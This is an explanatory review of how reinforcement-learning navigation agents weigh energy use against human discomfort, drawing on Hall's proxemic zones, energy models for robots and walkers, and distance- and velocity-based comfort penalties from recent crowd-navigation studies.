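# Human comfort as a reward term for navigation agents: trading energy against social intrusion

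## What a navigation reward is and why human comfort is written into it

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with robots moving among people in places such as museums, hospital corridors and shopping malls. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its goals while changing its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced".

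Many of these machines now learn to move by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each step. To limit both energy use and discomfort to people, a designer can put two penalties into the reward, one for the energy the machine uses and one for the discomfort it presumably causes, and let training find the movement with the highest total reward. Whether this works depends on details that are easier to see in a small example.

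### A room with someone in the way

Suppose an agent, meaning a robot or its simulated counterpart, has to cross a room 10 m long, and a person is standing halfway along the straight line to its goal. The agent can keep to that line until the last moment and brush past the person, or it can take a wide curve from the start. If both are treated as points, the shortest path that stays at least 30 cm from the person is 10.02 m long, and the shortest that stays at least 1.2 m away is 10.29 m. The more considerate route is 27 cm longer, which generally means it uses more energy.

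What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that maps what it observes (its own position, the goal, where the person is and how they are moving) to its next movement. Suppose it travels at 1 m/s and picks a movement ten times a second, so that the short route takes about 100 steps and the wide one about 103. Now give it the plainest possible reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting the person, 0 for every other step. Training aims at the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole crossing with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

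G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, and a goal 103 steps away is worth about 0.355. Discounting therefore favors the shorter route, even though the reward includes no penalty for distance. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) used the same effect in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the discounted values encode the expected time to the goal.

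Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, describe the agent as finding the better route through trial and error combined with feedback from the environment. The environment is usually a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the return from any situation, so that the agent could pick the movement that led to the best estimate. They first trained the network on existing trajectories, then ran 3,000 rounds of practice on randomly generated encounters, which took about nine hours. During practice, the agent occasionally made a random move in case it led to something better. In at least 90% of the encounters, the agent only had to travel more or less straight. They therefore kept the runs that ended in collisions in a separate store and drew on both stores in training, so that the network would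 not spend most of its time on cases it could learn little from.

### Why a collision penalty is not enough

The simulated neighbours in that training were copies of the same agent. They had positions, speeds and sizes, but they could not flinch. This kind of simulator produces no signal for annoyance, so annoyance affects the policy only if a designer writes it into the reward.

In the room, the plain reward has no term for passing 30 cm from someone's face. The agent reaches the goal without hitting anybody, and its return is the higher of the two. A safety margin around the person may not change this. Chen and colleagues set a minimum separation of 20 cm through their collision reward, and a pass at 30 cm satisfies it.

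A small penalty is enough to change the agent's choice. The two routes differ by 0.011 in return, so the wide curve becomes the better one if the penalty on the close pass, counted from the start of the crossing, exceeds 0.011. A designer can base this penalty on distance, speed or the direction the person faces. But to decide how large it should be, the designer also needs a standard for how near is too near, and roboticists have mostly borrowed theirs from an anthropologist.

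### Hall's four zones

Edward T. Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use space. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he sorted the distances between people into four zones, each with a near and a far phase. He first talked to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later cut to four after watching people in social situations. He set the boundaries between the zones at 18 inches, 4 feet and 12 feet, which robotics papers round to 0.45, 1.2 and 3.6 m.

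| Zone | Distance from the person | Typical use in Hall's account | Shortest path across the room that stays out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.45 m | comforting, wrestling, whispering | 10.04 m |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | talk on personal matters, at about arm's length | 10.29 m |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | impersonal business, casual gatherings | 12.73 m |
| Public | beyond 3.6 m | formal speech to an audience | none |

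The last column is calculated from the geometry of the room, assuming the room is wide enough. Keeping out of personal space lengthens the trip by 3%, and keeping out of social space lengthens it by 27%, so the designer's choice among Hall's boundaries greatly affects energy use. The usual choice is 1.2 m, the outer edge of personal space. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024) reports that researchers generally treat the personal zone as closed to a robot that is only passing by.

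Hall drew these distances from observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States. Many were business and professional people who he thought could be classed as intellectuals. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it described only the group in his sample, not human or even American behaviour in general. Even within that group, the distances varied with personality and surroundings, and noise or dim light brought people closer together.

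Hall's zones also describe a different situation, which seems to me too easily forgotten once they become circles on a robot's map. Kruse, Pandey and colleagues (2013) point out in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation* that his model covers only the distance people choose when they stand and deliberately interact. It does not cover walking round someone, queuing or moving in formation, and they call the transfer of his values to robots an open research question. The studies they and others review support this. In hallway trials by Pacchierotti and colleagues, participants generally felt better when the robot left a wider gap, but even that gap was only 0.4 m from the robot's hull to the person's centre, which is inside Hall's intimate zone. In another experiment, which Karwowski and colleagues describe, between 73% and 85% of participants found Hall's personal range comfortable for interacting with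 a robot. So a distance that is right for a robot that has come to talk can be off limits to one that is only passing.

The circle itself is doubtful too. Later researchers have proposed eggs, ellipses, lopsided shapes and zones that change with speed.

### Comfort, safety and acceptability

Kruse and colleagues define comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress for people in interaction with robots. Safety is the absence of harm, and each can occur without the other. They cite an experiment in which a robot drove towards people and reliably stopped half a metre short. People felt unsafe even though they were in no danger. Conversely, a motion can feel safe to an onlooker and still end in a collision. Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, instead count danger as part of discomfort, along with annoyance and stress. The distinction is worth keeping in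 a reward because a designer may accept a little annoyance for a shorter path but not even a minor injury.

Social acceptability is broader than either. It concerns whether people would approve of the behaviour given the place, the purpose and social conventions. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, where getting there matters more than politeness. Such a robot might startle everyone in the corridor and still behave acceptably. Conversely, participants in the hallway trials found a few passes unnatural even though the robot kept well clear of them. In the 10 m room, an agent that swings out 3.6 m to get round one standing person stays out of that person's space but may look broken.

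Francis and colleagues list eight principles, among them safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell where the robot is going) and politeness. They treat seven as objectives for the robot to optimise alongside its errand. The eighth, context, determines how much each of the others should count at a given moment. A comfort term with a fixed weight covers one of the seven objectives and does not account for context.

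### From cost maps to learned penalties

The museum guide robots RHINO and MINERVA, which worked among visitors in the late 1990s, kept a minimum distance from any obstacle or stopped to wait, and they treated visitors much like display cases.

The next step was to assign a higher cost to the space around a person. A path planner searches a map for the route with the lowest total cost, which on a plain map is just distance. In *COMPANION*, Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009) added social conventions, including personal space and keeping to one side of a hallway, to the planning of the whole route. *Social Robot Navigation* (Kirby, 2010) describes each convention as a mathematical cost function, which the planner combines with ordinary aims such as minimising distance. Kirby could change the robot's behaviour by changing the relative weights. She also tested the method by having a robot called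 Grace pass people in a hallway. They interpreted its movements by human social norms and ascribed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved.

Cost maps of this kind are now standard. Union College's *Proxemics with humans* describes the social layer in ROS, a widely used set of robot software, where the cost is highest close to a person and falls with distance along a bell curve. The college's team built its own version, in which it set the cost for each of Hall's zones in advance, based on its own observations.

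Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They argued that it is hard to specify what a well-mannered robot should do but easy to specify what it should *not* do. They kept the reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and added a fixed penalty whenever the nearest neighbour was in the wrong place relative to the agent. To teach passing on the right, for instance, they penalized the agent when someone coming the other way was a few metres ahead and on its right-hand side. Shrinking these penalty regions by 30% lengthened training from 700 rounds to 1,250, but their size had little effect on the final behaviour as long as training converged.

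The penalty led the agents to adopt the convention. In tests with two agents, those trained for right-handed rules followed them in 98% of passes, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings. Agents trained without the penalty had developed mixed habits, passing on the right and mostly overtaking on the right as well. Chen and colleagues report that the penalty increased extra time, meaning time beyond a straight run at full speed, by about 20%. This is a very small difference in seconds, from 0.25 to 0.27 without the penalty to 0.30 or 0.31 with it.

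Their tolerance for rough boundaries probably does not carry over to comfort. When two agents meet head-on, passing on either side is equally quick, so a crude penalty is enough to break the tie. But every extra centimetre of clearance around a person makes the path longer, so the agent will tend to pass where the penalty stops. Their norm penalty also covered only the side of passing, so an agent could meet someone head-on and pass at 30 cm on the correct side without a penalty. On the physical vehicle, they handled closeness separately by adding a comfort buffer to each pedestrian's estimated radius.

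In all of these systems, people wrote the reward formulas and chose the numbers. The alternative is to infer a reward from how people move or from what they say they like. Chen and colleagues avoided inferring it from movement because the statistics of human paths vary from person to person and even from one run to the next. People can at least read a written penalty and argue with it. Kruse and colleagues judge that removing behaviour people clearly dislike has been very successful, but that this approach struggles when nothing is plainly wrong and the behaviour could still be better.

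There is less evidence than the number of trained robots suggests on whether writing comfort as a penalty yields behaviour that people near the robot would accept. Chen and colleagues sent their vehicle through a busy university building at 1.2 m/s, with about ten people a minute coming within 2 m of it, and the safety driver never had to step in. However, they report no ratings from the students and tourists it passed. Gao and Huang found no agreed way of evaluating such robots, and three years later Kabir and Mysorewala still listed the lack of standard social metrics among the field's setbacks. Some researchers combine several measures into a weighted average, but *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) found the weights arbitrary in every instance it encountered. An agent can therefore score well on a comfort penalty, and on a benchmark built from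 similar distances, without anyone having asked the people nearby whether they were comfortable.

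## The energy term: from joules to a cost per step

In the 10 m room, passing the person at 1.2 m instead of 30 cm makes the trip 27 cm longer. Designers rarely work out how many joules those 27 cm take. The usual energy term is a fixed penalty for every step the agent takes, as in RLSLM, a recent reward for socially aware movement. This is easy to write and pushes the agent towards short trips. But it gives a step spent turning or speeding up the same penalty as any other, although a single stop can use several times as much energy as the whole detour.

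### Where a robot's energy goes

The tutorial *When Robotics Meets Wireless Communications* (2022) collects the energy models that roboticists use for wheeled machines. For a robot with two driven wheels, its formulas combine into a simple estimate of the power draw at any moment:

P = P₀ + F·max(|v|, b|ω|) + m·max(va, 0) + I·max(ωβ, 0)

P₀ is the power drawn by the electronics, which run whether or not the robot moves. F is the friction to overcome, v the speed, ω the turning rate and b half the distance between the wheels, so the second term covers both rolling and spinning on the spot. The last two terms are the power needed to speed up, in a straight line (mass m, acceleration a) and in rotation (rotational inertia I, angular acceleration β). They never go below zero because most wheeled robots have no hardware to recover energy when they brake. The formula leaves out the heat lost inside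 the motors.

The electronics can account for a large part of the total energy use. *Modeling the power consumption of a Wifibot* (2015) reports a measured idle draw of about 23 W for that robot. Suppose a robot with the same idle draw weighs 20 kg and has 10 N of friction to overcome (the weight and friction are made-up values). At 1 m/s it draws 33 W, or 33 J per metre, so the 27 cm detour takes about 9 J. Getting back up to speed after a stop takes 10 J, and each second of waiting takes 23 J, so stopping for two seconds to let someone pass uses about six times as much energy as the detour. At half the speed, the robot uses 70% more energy per metre because the electronics run for twice as long.

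### What walking costs a person

For a simulated pedestrian, the equivalent is metabolic energy. Brown, Seethapathi and Srinivasan (2020), in *A unified energy optimality criterion predicts human navigation paths and speeds*, had 17 people walk in circles of 1 to 4 m radius at set speeds and measured the oxygen they breathed in and the carbon dioxide they breathed out. This formula accounted for 88% of the variation in their energy use, in watts per kilogram of body mass:

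Ė = 2.204 + 1.213v² + 0.966ω²

Walking in a straight line uses the least energy per metre at 1.35 m/s, close to the speed people usually choose. At that speed it takes 3.27 J per kilogram per metre. At 1.5 m/s, walking in a circle of 1 m radius takes about 43% more energy than walking in a straight line. Brown and colleagues then extended the formula to include the energy used in sidestepping and changing speed, and used it to predict how people in earlier experiments had walked through doorways and round corners. The predictions matched well, although the formula had not been fitted to those experiments. People slowed down to turn and took longer paths to avoid sharp turns. These results are all for healthy adults.

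The formula for circles assumes a steady speed. For starting and stopping, Seethapathi, Jain and Srinivasan (2024), in *Walking speeds are lower for short distance and turning locomotion*, start from the kinetic energy, ½v² per kilogram, and divide it by the efficiency of muscles, about 0.25 when they speed the body up and 1.2 when they slow it down:

E = λ(1/0.25 + 1/1.2)·½v²

The factor λ is about 1.34 for people without an amputation. With this value, one stop and restart at 1.35 m/s takes 5.9 J/kg, as much energy as walking 1.8 m. The exact figure is uncertain because λ was fitted to the speeds people choose. Seethapathi and colleagues point out that a value inferred this way may reflect things other than energy, such as a concern for stability.

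In the room, a gentle curve that clears the person by 1.2 m takes a walker about 1.1 J/kg more energy than one that clears them by 30 cm, which is 3% of the energy for the trip. A single stop takes more than five times that extra energy, so the wider curve uses less energy overall if it saves the walker a stop.

### From joules to a charge per step

A designer could use these formulas directly in the reward. That requires knowing the robot's mass and friction and having a simulator that models acceleration, so most designers use a simpler method.

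One is control effort, the square of the control signal u added up over time, ∫‖u‖² dt. For an electric motor, u is the voltage, and power is k₁‖u‖² minus a term that depends on wheel speed. Dropping that term and adding up the rest over time gives control effort, up to a constant factor. According to the tutorial, the approximation is closer at low speeds.

In other models u is the acceleration, so the energy term penalises only changes in velocity. It doesn't penalise waiting or cruising at any steady speed, so an endlessly slow trip minimises it. Brown and colleagues raise this objection to theories in which walkers minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Such theories predict a sensible speed only if the researcher fixes the travel time separately.

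Path length is an even simpler measure of energy. At constant speed, a robot uses the same energy for each metre, so E = kD, where D is the distance and k is a constant. *When Robotics Meets Wireless Communications* traces this formula to research on a two-wheeled robot driving in a straight line, where energy was proportional to distance as long as the total travel time stayed the same. Many researchers have since adopted it, some because it is intuitive. In *An Enhanced RRT based Algorithm for Dynamic Path Planning and Energy Management* (2023), for instance, a robot plans its way back to a charging station at a fixed speed, assuming "for simplicity" that energy is proportional to distance.

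A penalty on path length ignores the energy used in turning, stopping, restarting and waiting. *Energy-efficient Path Planning for Ground Robots by Combining Air and Ground Measurements* (2019) notes that acceleration and turning usually use more energy than moving at constant speed. The resulting error can be large. In *A Graph-Based Approach to Generate Energy-Optimal Robot Trajectories in Polygonal Environments*, Beaver, Tron and Cassandras (2022) planned routes through clutter for a simplified vehicle whose controls set its acceleration. Their routes were about as long as those of two standard planners but required up to an order of magnitude less energy and computing time. A path-length penalty also ignores speed, although motors can be inefficient when they turn very slowly, so creeping past someone may use more energy per metre than passing at a normal pace.

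A constant energy penalty per time step works if the agent always moves at the same speed v. It covers vΔt metres in a step of Δt seconds, so a penalty of kvΔt per step adds up to kD over a path of length D. If the agent can change speed or stand still, the total penalty depends on travel time instead of distance. A step of waiting then gets the same penalty as a step of moving. This is roughly right for the robot above, which draws 23 W standing and 33 W driving, but not for a person, who uses only about a third as much power resting as walking. The constant penalty also favours walking too fast. A person walking at 2 m/s needs a third fewer steps than at 1.35 m/s, so the total penalty is lower, even though they use 8% more energy per metre.

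The constant hides the effect of payload. Friction and the energy needed to speed up both grow with mass, so a loaded delivery robot should incur a larger energy penalty per metre and per stop than an empty one. The load's position also matters. In *Relative velocity-based reward functions for crowd navigation of robots*, which is about power consumption despite its title, Yang and Li (2021) found that a 12 kg robot drew significantly more power as they moved weights away from its centre.

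A time penalty can be reasonable, and people seem to apply one when they walk. Carlisle, Kuo and Berman (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, found that minimising energy plus a penalty proportional to the walk's duration explained how people speed up and slow down better than the usual assumption that they minimise energy per distance. But a designer who calls the step penalty an energy term may expect it to save energy in situations where it only saves time. The discount factor also makes later arrival less valuable, so combining it with a step penalty penalises time twice.

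### A corner where the short way costs more

Suppose a person has to walk 5 m along a wall, turn the corner and walk 5 m along the other side. The shortest path follows the wall closely and turns 90° on the spot. The person can also move slightly away from the wall and take the corner in a curve of 1 m radius without slowing down. The table applies the walking formulas to a 70 kg person at 1.35 m/s, with ten simulator steps per second. It leaves out the start and end of the walk, which are the same for both paths.

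| Route | Length | Energy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall, with a turn on the spot | 10.00 m | 3,020 J | 84 |
| Curve of 1 m radius | 10.18 m | 2,490 J | 75 |

The curved route is 2% longer than the short route but uses 18% less energy. Per kilogram, the short route takes 32.7 J for walking, 4.6 J for the turn and 5.9 J for the stop and restart. The curved route takes 27.7 J for its straight parts and 7.8 J for the bend.

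A penalty on path length makes an agent choose the short route with the sharp corner, which is the wrong one. A penalty per step makes it choose the curve, but only because the sharp turn takes about a second. In some simulators, the turn takes no time. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot in a simulated crowd where every agent reaches its desired velocity instantly. Under that assumption, the short route takes 74 steps and the curve takes 75, so the penalty per step also favours the sharp corner.

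The difference is much smaller around the person in the room. The shortest path that stays 1.2 m away bends around them with a radius of 1.2 m. A bend with a 4 m radius is 1.5 cm longer but uses about 1% less energy. Path length is therefore a reasonable stand-in for energy when an agent only curves around a person, but a poor one when it has to turn sharply or stop.

### Smooth paths, energy and onlookers

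Smoothness affects energy use, and Guillén Ruiz, Calderita and colleagues (2020) asked in *Measuring Smoothness as a Factor for Efficient and Socially Accepted Robot Motion* whether people also prefer it. They first drove a real robot along paths of different shapes, each 67.2 m long, at 0.25 m/s, and recorded its power draw with current and voltage sensors. The robot had four mecanum wheels, whose small rollers let it move in any direction.

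| Shape of path | Power draw |
|---|---|
| Straight | 3.76 W |
| Zigzag, from 15° to 75° | 5.45 to 8.93 W |
| Square corners | 10.12 W |
| Curves of 34 to 46 cm radius | 5.2 down to 4.49 W |
| Curves of 58 and 74 cm radius | 1.92 and 1.8 W |

Every curved path drew less power than every zigzag, and wider curves drew less than tighter ones. The two widest curves drew even less than the straight line. Guillén Ruiz and colleagues attribute this to the wheels, which may need more effort to hold a straight course. That is plausible, but the commands for those two curves also differed in another setting, so the sudden drop from 4.49 to 1.92 W may not come from smoothness. The results are in watts, but at the stated speed each path takes about 270 seconds, so the straight line uses roughly 1,000 J and the square corners 2,700 J, or more if the turns took extra time. The readings are so low that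 they probably exclude the onboard computer. With 23 W of electronics added, as on the Wifibot, square corners would draw about 24% more than a straight line instead of 2.7 times as much.

In the second experiment, volunteers watched videos of a simulated robot crossing a room and answered questions about each path. In two of the five scenes, two people stood facing each other, and the robot went either between them or around them. The other three scenes contained only furniture. The survey was long and many people dropped out. 46 people answered for the first scene, 24 for the second and 14 for the last.

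When the robot went around the pair, respondents rated the zigzag 3.29 for social appropriateness and the smoothest curve 4.17, on what appears to be a five-point scale. They also found the smoothest curve the easiest to predict. Between a zigzag and a curve, the curve is better for both energy and acceptance, so a designer does not have to trade one against the other.

The path with square corners does not fit this pattern. It drew the most power, yet only 12.5% of respondents said they would mind the robot going around the pair this way, against 16.7% for the smoothest curve. That is a difference of one person out of 24, so the square path did about as well as the smoothest curve. Comments suggested that this was because the square path kept the robot further away. Distance also mattered more than shape when respondents judged whether the robot took people into account. All the paths around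 the pair scored above 4, and all the paths between them scored below 3.3. Guillén Ruiz and colleagues conclude that a social robot should give up some efficiency and take longer paths if these keep it away from people.

Power was measured on one set of paths, and people rated videos of another set, which also differed in length. The agreement between power and ratings therefore applies only to kinds of path shape.

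Designers can reward smoothness directly. In the crowd simulation of Zhou and colleagues, the basic reward does not penalize energy use or ordinary steps, and they add a penalty for abrupt changes in curvature. They state that smoother paths save energy, but they did not measure the saving. The penalty is also zero for walking in a steady tight circle, although that takes a lot of energy. In a dense crowd of 20 simulated pedestrians, the penalty cut the average trip from 17.2 to 13.4 seconds and the collision rate from 12.9% to 9.8%. However, the discomfort rate, which counts how often the robot came within half a metre of somebody, rose from 7.6% to 9.0%. With five pedestrians in both training and testing, the discomfort rate fell from 5.6% to 3.0%. A smoothness penalty does not replace a comfort term, because a smooth path can still pass close to people.

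### How people trade time against room

People make the same kind of trade when they walk through a crowd. In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, Suchojad, Sohn and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a hurry people were in. Students wearing headsets physically walked through a virtual train station, 5 m wide and 6 m long, to one of two gates. They had to get past benches in the middle of the room and cross two rows of people walking from side to side. Each student did 84 trials. In the first experiment, with 19 usable participants, the deadline was always 12 seconds and the number and position of the people on the benches varied. In the second, with 18, the benches were always full and the deadline was 8, 10 or 12 seconds.

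In the first experiment, participants left room for sitters' legs even when the benches they passed were empty, and moved out further when the benches were occupied. The average trial took between 9.32 and 9.54 seconds depending on where people sat, so moving out further added about 0.2 seconds at most.

In the second experiment, the average distance from the middle of the room stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 m at all three deadlines. The Bayes factor was 0.19, which means that the data were about five times as likely if the deadline made no difference as if it did. These results contradict the summary by Suchojad and colleagues, which says that participants gave the sitters less room as time pressure rose.

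Participants did change how they crossed the rows of walkers. With 10 or 12 seconds, they aimed for the middle of the gap between two people. With 8 seconds, they crossed close behind the person who had just passed. They probably gave up this margin, but kept their distance from the benches, because crossing early saved more time. The walkers were 2.5 m apart and moved at 1.3 m/s, so waiting for the middle of a gap took about a second per row. Cutting in towards the benches would have saved almost no time.

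An agent with a single weight on comfort could show the same pattern, since it would also give up room where that saves the most time. But its penalty for time would have to rise unevenly as the deadline gets shorter, because participants crossed the rows in much the same way at 12 and 10 seconds and changed their behaviour only at 8, a deadline they often missed. A constant penalty per step represents only one degree of hurry. The experiments also measured time, not energy. The strangers were simulated, so the results show how much room people in a hurry choose to leave, but not whether those they pass would find it enough.

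## The comfort term: penalties built from distance and speed

How close a trained agent will pass to people to save time depends on the formula that turns its movements into a discomfort penalty. Most formulas start from the distance to the nearest person, but they differ in the distance at which the penalty begins and in whether speed affects it. A few instead measure how much the person has to change their own movement.

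### A linear penalty inside a set distance

The simplest comfort term is zero beyond a set distance and grows steadily inside it. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, train a robot to steer directly from laser scans and use this version:

r = −(dₛ − d)·Δt/2  for 0 < d < dₛ

Here d is the gap between the robot's edge and the nearest person's edge, dₛ is 0.2 m, and Δt, the length of a step, is 0.25 s. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. The penalty is largest just before contact, where it approaches 0.2 × 0.25/2 = 0.025 per step. At four steps per second, the penalty for a full second of near-contact is at most 0.1, a tenth of the goal reward.

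Most passes incur much smaller penalties. Suppose the robot and the person are discs of 30 cm radius, and the robot passes at 1 m/s with a gap of 10 cm. The penalties total about 0.025 over the whole pass. In the 10 m room, widening the gap to 20 cm removes the penalty and makes the trip only 3 cm longer, so an agent should learn to do it. But the agent gains nothing from widening the gap further, and 20 cm is well inside Hall's intimate zone. In a crowd, where keeping clear of someone can mean waiting for them to pass, the agent may do better to accept the penalty.

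The factor Δt keeps the penalty per second the same whatever the length of a step. *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) uses an older version without this factor as its baseline, with a penalty of 0.1 − d/2 per step inside 0.2 m. At a step of 0.25 s, that is four times the newer penalty. Under the older version, shortening the step from 0.25 s to 0.1 s multiplies the total penalty for the same pass by 2.5.

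Van Der Meer and colleagues evaluate their robot by the share of the trip it spends more than 0.5 m from everyone. The penalty ends at 0.2 m, so it gives the robot no direct incentive to stay that far away. Across nine simulated scenarios, three versions trained with the same reward spent between 87.9% and 90.1% of the trip more than 0.5 m from everyone.

### Penalties that depend on the robot's speed

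Under the linear penalty, a robot that passes someone at half the speed incurs twice the penalty for the same gap, because it spends twice as long inside the zone. A designer would presumably want a smaller penalty for the slower pass.

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, multiply the distance penalty by a factor that grows with the robot's speed v:

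r = −0.15 · Σ max(0, 1 − dᵢ/0.5) · (1 + v/v_max)

The sum runs over all pedestrians, and dᵢ is the distance to pedestrian i in metres. At top speed, the penalty for each step inside the zone is twice what it would be if the robot stood still. A faster pass still has a smaller total penalty because the robot spends less time in the zone. That time is proportional to 1/v, so the total penalty for passing a stationary pedestrian is proportional to (1 + v/v_max)/v. This is 2/v_max at top speed and 3/v_max at half speed, which is 50% more. The total would be the same at every speed if the penalty per second were proportional to v, and it would increase with speed if the penalty per second grew more than proportionally.

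The 0.5 m in this formula also covers less space than it seems to. Vaglio and colleagues measure the distance to the centre of the pedestrian's body, which they simulate as a disc of 0.4 m radius, and their robot has a radius of 0.2 m. If they also measure from the robot's centre, the penalty starts only once the two discs overlap by 10 cm. Their simulator allows this overlap because it counts a collision only when the robot touches a shoe. For a robot of the same size, the 0.2 m gap of Van Der Meer and colleagues corresponds to 0.7 m between centres, so their penalty zone is larger.

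Vaglio and colleagues add a separate term for yielding. When a pedestrian is within 1.5 m and inside a 90° sector in front of the robot, the robot earns up to 0.1 per step for standing nearly still and is penalized for moving. Both amounts increase as the pedestrian gets closer. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.02, so a robot that stops 0.75 m in front of someone earns a net 0.03 for each step it stays there. This rewards the robot for loitering in front of people who are standing still. It did not become a problem in the tests, since the best policy ran out of time in only 0.7% of trips.

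Policies trained on the same reward with three standard algorithms stood still in 32%, 15% and 5% of the steps in which they should have yielded. How considerately a trained robot behaves therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward formula, even in the simulator the formula was written for.

### Relative velocity

Maddumage and colleagues use the velocity of the person relative to the robot. Their penalty has the shape of a bell that stretches in the direction in which the two are closing in on each other. If u is the relative speed, x the robot's distance from the person along that direction and y its distance to the side, the formula for a robot in the person's relative path is:

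R = A · exp(−c[(u + 1)^−1.8 · x² + (u + 1)^0.2 · y²])

The constants A (which is negative) and c make R equal −0.25 at contact and −0.01 at a gap of 20 cm when the relative speed is zero. The penalty cannot exceed the collision penalty, and an offset of 0.01 brings it to zero at the edge of the zone. At each step, only the pedestrian with the largest penalty counts.

Maddumage and colleagues chose the exponent 1.8 by considering two agents of 0.5 m radius walking straight towards each other at 1.5 m/s each. They estimated that these agents need a gap of 2.5 m to stop in time. At their relative speed of 3 m/s, the formula gives almost the full collision penalty at gaps of about 2.5 m or less, which creates a strong incentive to turn away early.

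The zone narrows at the sides as the relative speed rises. At 3 m/s its edge is less than 5 cm from the person, compared with 20 cm when the relative speed is zero. A robot that passes someone in the opposite direction with a gap of 5 cm therefore incurs no penalty, although the linear term would have penalised it. The formula discourages collision courses, which is useful for safety, but it does not discourage fast passes that come very close without a collision.

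Maddumage and colleagues trained four existing navigation methods with each reward and tested them on 500 encounters at each of four crowd sizes. With 20 pedestrians, SARL's success rate rose from 44% to 59%, while SOADRL's fell from 34% to 25%. The average minimum time to collision rose for three of the four methods. They use this as their social measure, but it is close to what the reward penalises, and they do not report how near the robots came to people.

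### A field built from Hall's zones

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, replace the sharp boundary with a field that surrounds each person and fades with distance. It is a sum of four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones:

φ(d) = Σ Aₖ · exp(−(d − μₖ)²/(2σₖ²))

| Zone | Centre of the curve, μ | Width, σ | Height, A |
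|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

The field falls from 0.62 at the person's position to 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.17 at 1.2 m and 0.03 at 3.6 m. Unlike the linear penalty, it still has some effect several metres away. Soualhi and colleagues add up the fields of everyone within 5 m and map the sum to the range 0 to 1 with 1 − e^(−sum). The resulting value is higher between two people standing together than beside either of them, which discourages the robot from going between them.

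The robot's cost C is a weighted average of this map over the 5 m disc around the robot, rather than the map's value at the robot's own position. The weights follow a bell curve centred on the robot with a standard deviation of 3.33 m, so a person 1.2 m away counts almost as much as one 0.45 m away. Although the reward multiplies changes in C by λ = 15, approaching a single person from 1.2 m to 0.45 m lowers the reward by only about 0.05 before discounting, while each metre of progress towards the goal adds 1 and arriving adds 10. C changes faster when someone three or four metres away comes closer. With these settings, C seems to measure how crowded the robot's surroundings are more than how close the robot is to any one person.

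### The crowd experiments

Soualhi and colleagues tested the field in the CrowdNav simulator with 15 pedestrians, who steered by ORCA, a standard rule for avoiding collisions. In one scenario the pedestrians started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side, and in the other they walked along a corridor. The robot could move in any direction and knew only where the people within 5 m were, not how fast they were walking.

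The experiments used two existing neural networks for crowd navigation, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, each trained with four versions of the reward. Every version included 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and the reduction in distance to the goal at each step. The basic version had no comfort term. The others added Nishimura and Yonetani's distance penalty, the relative-velocity penalty of Maddumage and colleagues, or the new field. Each combination of network and reward had three training runs of ten million steps, with different random seeds, followed by 100 test trips. The table gives the averages without a comfort term and with the field.

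| Scenario and network | Trips that reached the goal | Path length | Time within 0.45 m of someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, AttnGraph | 83% → 87% | 11.78 → 12.56 m | 11.08% → 6.55% |
| Circle, MultiSoc | 88% → 89% | 10.90 → 11.85 m | 12.51% → 9.20% |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 72% → 74% | 15.35 → 16.23 m | 10.90% → 5.49% |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 60% → 80% | 14.59 → 16.20 m | 10.08% → 8.19% |

The field reduced close encounters in all four cases and lengthened the path by 6% to 11%. For AttnGraph in the circle, the robot travelled 78 cm further and spent about half a second less within 0.45 m of people, in a trip of roughly 12 seconds. The robot also moved more smoothly in every case, which may recover some of the energy the longer path uses.

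In one case, the relative-velocity penalty worked surprisingly well for a designer who cares about energy. With AttnGraph in the circle, it cut the time spent within 0.45 m to 7.28%, and the path was no longer than without a comfort term (11.73 m). That reduction was more than four fifths of the one the field achieved. In the corridor, however, the same network reached its goal in only 59% of trips with this penalty, compared with 72% without it.

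The intrusion figures cover only the trips that reached the goal, so they exclude how the robot behaved before it hit someone. Soualhi and colleagues call the area within 0.45 m personal space, but Hall calls it the intimate zone. They don't report the time within 1.2 m, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone. They also leave a study with human participants to future work.

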